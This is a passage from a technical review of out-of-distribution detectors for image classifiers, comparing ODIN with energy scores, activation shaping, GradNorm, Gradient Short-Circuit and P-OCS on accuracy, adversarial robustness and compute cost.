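| ODIN | 25.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 28.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 31.0% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 32.5% |

Under attack, OOD images usually score higher than ID images, so a detector that works well on natural images can fail almost completely after changes too small to see.

Under attack, ODIN has a higher AUROC than softmax, but this is weak evidence of protection because the attack targeted the network's ordinary softmax output, not the score ODIN computes after its own perturbation. An attack designed for ODIN's score could lower its AUROC further. ODIN also adds to the scores of OOD images that the attacker has already made look more in-distribution.

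### ODIN and PRO under newer attacks

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested ODIN and PRO on the same networks, attacking either the ID images or the OOD images. They also propose ROSS, a detector that scores 25 copies of each image with random noise added. ROSS takes the median score and gives a bonus to images whose scores are both high and stable. These are AUROC figures for attacks of at most 4/255 per pixel value:

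| Detector | CIFAR-10, ID attacked | CIFAR-10, OOD attacked | CIFAR-100, ID attacked | CIFAR-100, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.7% | 25.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| GEN | 52.4% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| PRO on GEN | 71.9% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| ROSS on GEN | 72.0% | 71.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |

Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN gives some protection against attacks that raise scores and PRO against attacks that lower them, so each is exposed to the opposite attack. ODIN's figures for CIFAR-100 fit this, although the paper's text swaps the two numbers. But the pattern doesn't always hold. On CIFAR-10, PRO improves GEN by 17 to 19 points against both attacks, and on CIFAR-100 it makes almost no difference against either.

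Both methods fail under stronger attacks. When the attack changes the OOD images by up to 8/255, AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 5.6% for ODIN and 10.5% for PRO on GEN. The attacks again targeted the underlying score, so an attacker who also accounted for the detector's own perturbation might need smaller changes.

ROSS is more robust, but it does worse on unaltered images. Its average AUROC with GEN on these images is 84.7% for CIFAR-10 and 69.8% for CIFAR-100, while Chen and colleagues report 90.3% and 80.2% for GEN alone on the same benchmark. Using less noise recovers most of the lost AUROC on CIFAR-10 but also removes most of the protection against strong attacks.

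### Attacks on the classifier

An attacker may alter an image to change its predicted label rather than to fool the detector. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors would flag such images, and judged all 16 inadequate. Under a standard attack with many small steps, ODIN's AUROC was 33.3% for CIFAR-10 and 0.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 43.6% and 4.1% for softmax. The attack can leave the network very confident in the wrong label, so a detector that relies on confidence scores the altered images as more familiar than the originals. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distances between features, reached 84.5% and nearly 100% in the same tests.

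Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag slightly altered images of known classes. Chen, Li and colleagues count them as in-distribution because they still show the same thing. At a threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ODIN flagged only 4% of the altered ones. By their definition, ODIN was right to accept the rest, but the system would still act on a wrong label.

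### Training a network to resist attacks

Adversarially training the classifier alone doesn't make its detector safe. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on attacked ID images, the softmax score's FPR95 under attack was still 98.4%. On unaltered images, its AUROC fell from 91.6% to 87.2%. They didn't test PRO, but their result shows that adversarial training doesn't always improve OOD detection.

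Their own method, ALOE, also trains the network to give low confidence to attacked images from a large collection of outliers. Under the same attack, FPR95 falls to 54.0%, and adding ODIN lowers it further to 41.6%. ODIN can therefore still help after training has made the network more robust. On CIFAR-100, however, the combination accepts 88.5% of attacked OOD images.

More recent defences improve on this but remain vulnerable. HALO trains on attacks in both directions, and its AUROC under attack is on average 7.07 points higher than that of the next best method. *RODEO* (2025) tests a detector that treats one CIFAR-10 class as familiar and the other nine as outliers, so its results are not directly comparable with those above. The detector's average AUROC falls from 87.4% on unaltered images to about 70% under strong attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution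 Detection* (2025) aims to protect against attacks on both ID and OOD images without a large outlier collection. All these defences require special training, so they are not post-hoc, unlike ODIN and PRO.

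## Can cheaper detectors match the gain without backpropagating to the input?

Detectors that don't backpropagate to the input can usually match the gain on far-OOD images. The energy score needs only the logits from the first forward pass and detects these images about as well as ODIN. Activation shaping, which adjusts the features just before the network computes its logits, does much better than ODIN and takes little more compute than plain classification. There is less evidence on near-OOD images, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the perturbation.

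### Max logit and energy

Both scores come straight from the logits:

max logit score = largest logit

energy score = log [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit N)]

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement for the softmax score. If S is the ordinary softmax score, then

energy score = largest logit − log S

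With ten classes, the maximum softmax probability S is at least 0.1, so the energy score exceeds the max logit by at most 2.3. For a confident prediction, the two scores are almost equal.

The max logit differs from ODIN's high-temperature ranking only in not subtracting the mean logit. Like that ranking, max logit and energy both put the earlier example of the cat (logits 8, 7, 0 and 0) and the airplane (5, 2, 2 and 2) in the right order:

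| Score | Cat (ID) | Airplane (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Largest logit minus mean | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| Max logit | 8 | 5 |
| Energy | 8.31 | 5.14 |

Max logit and energy also change when all the logits shift by the same amount, which leaves softmax probabilities unchanged at any temperature. If logits of 4, 2 and 0 all drop by three, the energy score falls from 4.14 to 1.14.

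This sensitivity also weakens the theory behind the energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the score of familiar images, so that it reflects how likely an image is under the training data. But adding 5 to every logit of an image raises its energy score by 5 and leaves its probabilities, and therefore its training loss, unchanged. Since the loss alone can't determine the energy score, the support for using it comes from experiments.

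A high temperature helps the softmax score but hurts the energy score. With a temperature, the energy score becomes T · log Σ exp(logit / T), which for large T is approximately

T · log N + mean logit + (variance of the logits) / (2T)

The first term is the same for every image, and the last shrinks as T grows, so the ranking increasingly depends on the mean logit, which ordinary training keeps close to zero for every image. Liu and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 made detection worse, so they leave T at 1 and have no settings to tune.

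In tests on Wide ResNets, averaged over six OOD collections, the energy score did slightly better than ODIN. On CIFAR-10, FPR95, which in this section means the share of OOD images accepted, was 33.0% for energy, 35.7% for ODIN and 51.0% for softmax. On CIFAR-100, it was 73.6%, 74.6% and 80.4%, respectively. The energy score's advantage over softmax was less consistent in AUROC. On textures, its AUROC was 85.2%, compared with 88.5% for softmax.

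*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* also compares energy and ODIN on ImageNet, where energy's FPR95 was about two points lower on both networks tested. The difference in running time is much larger. *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports that energy took 1.05 times as long as softmax, and ODIN 3.05 times as long, for single images on a DenseNet.

### Activation shaping

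The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, such as the 2,048 in a ResNet-50. Activation shaping changes these features before that step. It runs the compute-heavy part of the network only once and needs no gradients.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which sets most of an image's features to zero and adjusts the rest. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduced SCALE, which keeps all the features and only rescales them. Both methods normally compute the energy score from the resulting logits.

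For each image, let t be a chosen percentile of its features, such as the 90th. Let s₁ be the sum of all the features, s₂ the sum of those at or above t, and n how many of those there are. Each method then replaces a feature h as follows:

| Method | If h is below t | If h is at or above t |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | 0 | h |
| ASH-B | 0 | s₁ / n |
| ASH-S | 0 | h · exp(s₁ / s₂) |
| SCALE | h · exp(s₁ / s₂) | h · exp(s₁ / s₂) |

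SCALE is close to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each image. Ignoring the last layer's biases, multiplying the features by a factor multiplies the logits by the same factor, which is equivalent to dividing them by a temperature below 1. A factor shared by all images would not change how they rank by max logit, so any benefit must come from how the factor varies between images.

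Suppose two images each have ten features that add up to 12, and t separates the top two from the rest. In the ID image the top two add up to 6, so the factor is exp(12/6), or 7.4. In the OOD image they add up to 10, so the factor is exp(12/10), or 3.3. If both images had a largest logit of 8, SCALE would raise it to about 59 for the ID image and 27 for the OOD image. SCALE therefore helps detection if ID images spread their total more evenly over their features than OOD images do, and makes it worse if the reverse is true.

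In ASH, the scaling seems to matter more than the pruning. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the energy score alone had an FPR95 of 58.4%, and pruning 60% of the features lowered it only to 50.3%. Pruning 90% and multiplying the rest by s₁/s₂ gave 36.7%, and using exp(s₁/s₂) instead gave 22.8%. The pruning threshold also has to be set for each image. When Djurisic and colleagues calculated one threshold from the training data and used it for all images, FPR95 rose from 22.8% to 54.7%.

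Replacing the surviving features with random numbers between 0 and 10 still gave an FPR95 of 45.4%, better than energy or ODIN. This suggests that much of the useful information is in which features are large.

### ODIN with and without activation shaping

Djurisic and colleagues also ran ODIN themselves and combined it with ASH. The CIFAR results are for a DenseNet and six OOD collections, and the ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50 and four. All figures are average FPR95:

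| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.7% | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| ODIN | 25.7% | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Energy | 26.6% | 68.3% | 57.5% |
| Softmax with ASH | 48.9% | 76.0% | 37.9% |
| ODIN with ASH | 15.4% | 38.5% | 28.6% |
| Energy with ASH | 15.1% | 41.4% | 22.8% |

Without ASH, ODIN beats energy on all three datasets, by up to 7 points. This differs from the results of Liu and colleagues. With ASH, ODIN beats energy only on CIFAR-100 and is 6 points worse on ImageNet. Energy with ASH, which needs one forward pass, beats plain ODIN by 11 to 28 points.

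The comparison somewhat favours ASH because Djurisic and colleagues report its results at the best pruning percentage for each dataset, whereas ODIN used a single ε for both CIFAR datasets. But the percentage doesn't need to be exact, since ASH-S had an FPR95 of 22.8% to 26.6% on ImageNet at every percentage they report from 80% to 95%.

A bigger limitation is that the table's OOD images are scenes, textures, house numbers, plants and animals, with no near-OOD test such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Djurisic and colleagues ran that test separately and found that ASH improved detection, but they compared it only with softmax and energy.

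ASH can also reduce classification accuracy, from 76.1% to 75.0% on ImageNet if the ResNet-50 also uses the shaped features to predict labels. A system can avoid this by computing the label from the original features, which means running only the last layer twice. That adds about 2 million multiplications to the roughly 4 billion for the whole network.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines activation shaping with a distance-based score and reports an FPR95 4.91 points lower than SCALE's.

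### GradNorm, a gradient score that needs no backward pass

GradNorm, the detector proposed in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, uses the size of a gradient as its score. The gradient is taken with respect to the last layer's weights, not the image. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from an even split across all N classes:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p_c + constant

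where the sum runs over the classes c. Three steps give the gradient at T = 1:

1. Changing the logit of class c changes the loss at a rate of p_c − 1/N.
2. That logit is a weighted sum of the features, so changing the weight on feature hᵢ changes the logit at a rate of hᵢ.
3. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is hᵢ · (p_c − 1/N).

GradNorm adds up the absolute values over all weights. Each term is a product of one number that depends only on the feature and one that depends only on the class, so the double sum splits in two:

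GradNorm = (Σ |hᵢ|) × (Σ |p_c − 1/N|)

The first factor is the total size of the features, and the second measures how uneven the predicted probabilities are. The first forward pass has already computed both, so the detector can multiply them without backpropagation. If an image's features add up to 10 and its probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the second factor is 1.07 and the score is 10.7.

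The second factor is often a linear function of the softmax score S. The differences p_c − 1/N add up to zero, so if only the top class is above 1/N, their absolute values add up to exactly 2 · (S − 1/N). This case is common with ten classes, but with 1,000, several classes will often exceed 1/N (0.1%), and the factor can then rank images differently from S.

On a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% over four OOD collections, compared with 73.0% for ODIN and 71.0% for energy. Its two factors, feature size and the output term, did much worse alone, at 71.0% and 73.2%. Using the gradients of all the network's weights, which does require a full backward pass, raised the average to 69.4%.

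### Do the gradients themselves contribute anything?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested whether scores like GradNorm owe their success to gradients. They took networks trained on MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10 and used each of the other two datasets as OOD, which makes six pairs. They compared seven gradient scores, most of them computed both for the last layer and for all layers, with two output terms that involve no gradients:

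- Σ |p_c − 1/N|, the output factor of GradNorm, had an average AUROC of 93.5%.
- Σ p_c · (1 − p_c), which is small when the prediction is confident, had an average AUROC of 93.3%.

The best gradient score, ExGrad, reached 92.6%. It measures the average size of the gradient when labels are drawn from the network's predicted probabilities.

These differences are small, and AUROC varied by several points between pairs. The plain softmax score also reached 93.2%, so on these datasets the gradient scores failed to beat the simplest baseline. The results on ImageNet were different:

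| Score | Average AUROC, six small pairs | Average AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Output factor of GradNorm | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Energy | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| GradNorm (last layer) | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad (last layer) | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Feature size × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

On ImageNet, GradNorm beats every score that uses only the output. Multiplying the energy score by feature size does even better on all four OOD collections and needs no gradients. On the small datasets, however, multiplying by feature size usually makes detection worse.

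ExGrad may do poorly on ImageNet because it multiplies two factors that tend to offset each other. For the last layer, the score equals twice the feature size times Σ p_c · (1 − p_c). Feature size tends to be larger for ID images, while the sum tends to be smaller.

Igoe and colleagues conclude that earlier methods get nothing from gradients that a developer couldn't obtain more easily. For GradNorm, the factorisation makes this certain. Their experiments don't establish it for ODIN, which they cite but didn't test. They measured gradients with respect to the network's weights, whereas ODIN uses gradients with respect to the image. The rate at which a logit changes with pixel value xⱼ is

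Σ wᵢ · ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ

where wᵢ is the weight on feature i. The forward pass doesn't provide the rates ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ, which depend on every layer between the pixels and the features. The input gradient therefore contains information that the features and probabilities don't, though that information may not help detection.

Feature size can also be useful in a network trained for it. In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee train a classifier whose logits are cosines, then divide the size of an image's features by its Mahalanobis distance from the training classes. They report better results than ODIN in every test on a DenseNet, without perturbing the input or tuning any detection settings. But the method can't be used with an existing classifier without retraining it.

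### Gradient Short-Circuit

Another way to save computation is to keep the idea of an intervention but apply it to late features instead of the image. *Gradient Short-Circuit* assumes that an OOD image's false confidence depends on a few features, while an ID image's confidence is spread over many. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the features.
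3. Set the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients to zero.
4. Estimate the new logits and compute their energy score.

The gradient only has to travel from the logit back to the features, not to the pixels. To avoid a second forward pass, the method estimates each new logit from the old one with a first-order approximation:

new logit ≈ old logit + Σ (gradient of the logit for feature i) × (change in feature i)

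By default, the method changes the features in the penultimate layer. The approximation is exact if these features feed directly into a linear last layer. For example, if a feature has a value of 2 and weights of 1.5 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", setting it to zero lowers the "cat" and "dog" logits by exactly 3 and 0.4.

At the penultimate layer, the method needs no backward pass either, because the gradients are the last layer's weights. They are the same for every image with the same predicted class, so a developer could store a list of features to remove for each class. ID and OOD images with the same predicted class therefore have the same gradients, which conflicts with the paper's explanation that gradient directions are consistent around ID images and disorganised around OOD images.

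At earlier layers the approximation is no longer exact, and the saving is less clear. The energy score needs all the new logits, but one backward pass gives the gradient of only one logit.

The method took 1.98 times as long as softmax, compared with 3.05 times for ODIN and 3.78 times for a version of the method with a second forward pass. The times for both versions of the method seem too long for the default setting, where each should take hardly longer than the energy score. The code may have run more of the network than it needed to.

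The reported accuracy is very high. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 23.2%, against 58.1% for ODIN and 41.4% for ASH. But several figures in the paper are inconsistent:

- It describes the results as averages of five new runs, yet the ODIN and ASH averages match those that Djurisic and colleagues had already printed, to two decimal places.
- The ImageNet results for softmax, ODIN and energy are identical on a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2, which are very different networks.
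- A separate test of the default setting on CIFAR-100 gives an FPR95 of 25.8% instead of 23.2%.

The method may still work well, but the size of its advantage over ODIN needs an independent test.

### Random changes to late features

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents P-OCS, a detector that uses no gradients. It relies on the observation that ID features vary mostly along a limited number of directions, while OOD features vary more along the remaining ones. A developer finds the main directions in advance by applying principal component analysis to the features of ID images.

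For a test image, P-OCS subtracts the average ID features and splits the result into a part along the main directions and a remainder, r. It leaves the main part alone and multiplies the remainder by a random matrix A, which rotates and stretches it. The score is the distance that the features move:

score = ‖A r − r‖

A larger distance suggests an OOD image. Huang and colleagues found no improvement from repeating the step. The method needs one forward pass and no backward pass. It never recomputes the logits, so unlike Gradient Short-Circuit, it doesn't approximate the network's output.

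The random step may not be necessary. If the rotation is uniformly random and the stretching factors all follow the same distribution, the average squared distance is a constant times ‖r‖². A detector could then use the length of the remainder and get the same ranking on average, without the added noise.

Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on skin images, but they don't name the OOD images they used. For the version without the random step, they report an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04%. These two figures can't both be right, because an FPR95 of 42% means that the area above the ROC curve is at least 0.42 × 0.05, or 2.1%, which limits AUROC to 97.9%. On ImageNet, P-OCS did better than three detectors that cap large features before scoring, but they don't compare it with ODIN.

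The paper also reports no running times. It describes the overhead as negligible because the work per image grows with the square of the number of features. For a ResNet-50, that is about 4 million multiplications, a thousandth of a forward pass. However, the published algorithm also draws a new random rotation for every image. The number of operations in the standard method for generating one grows with the cube of the matrix size. For 2,048 features, that means billions of operations, comparable to the forward pass itself. Reusing one stored matrix for all images would avoid this computation.
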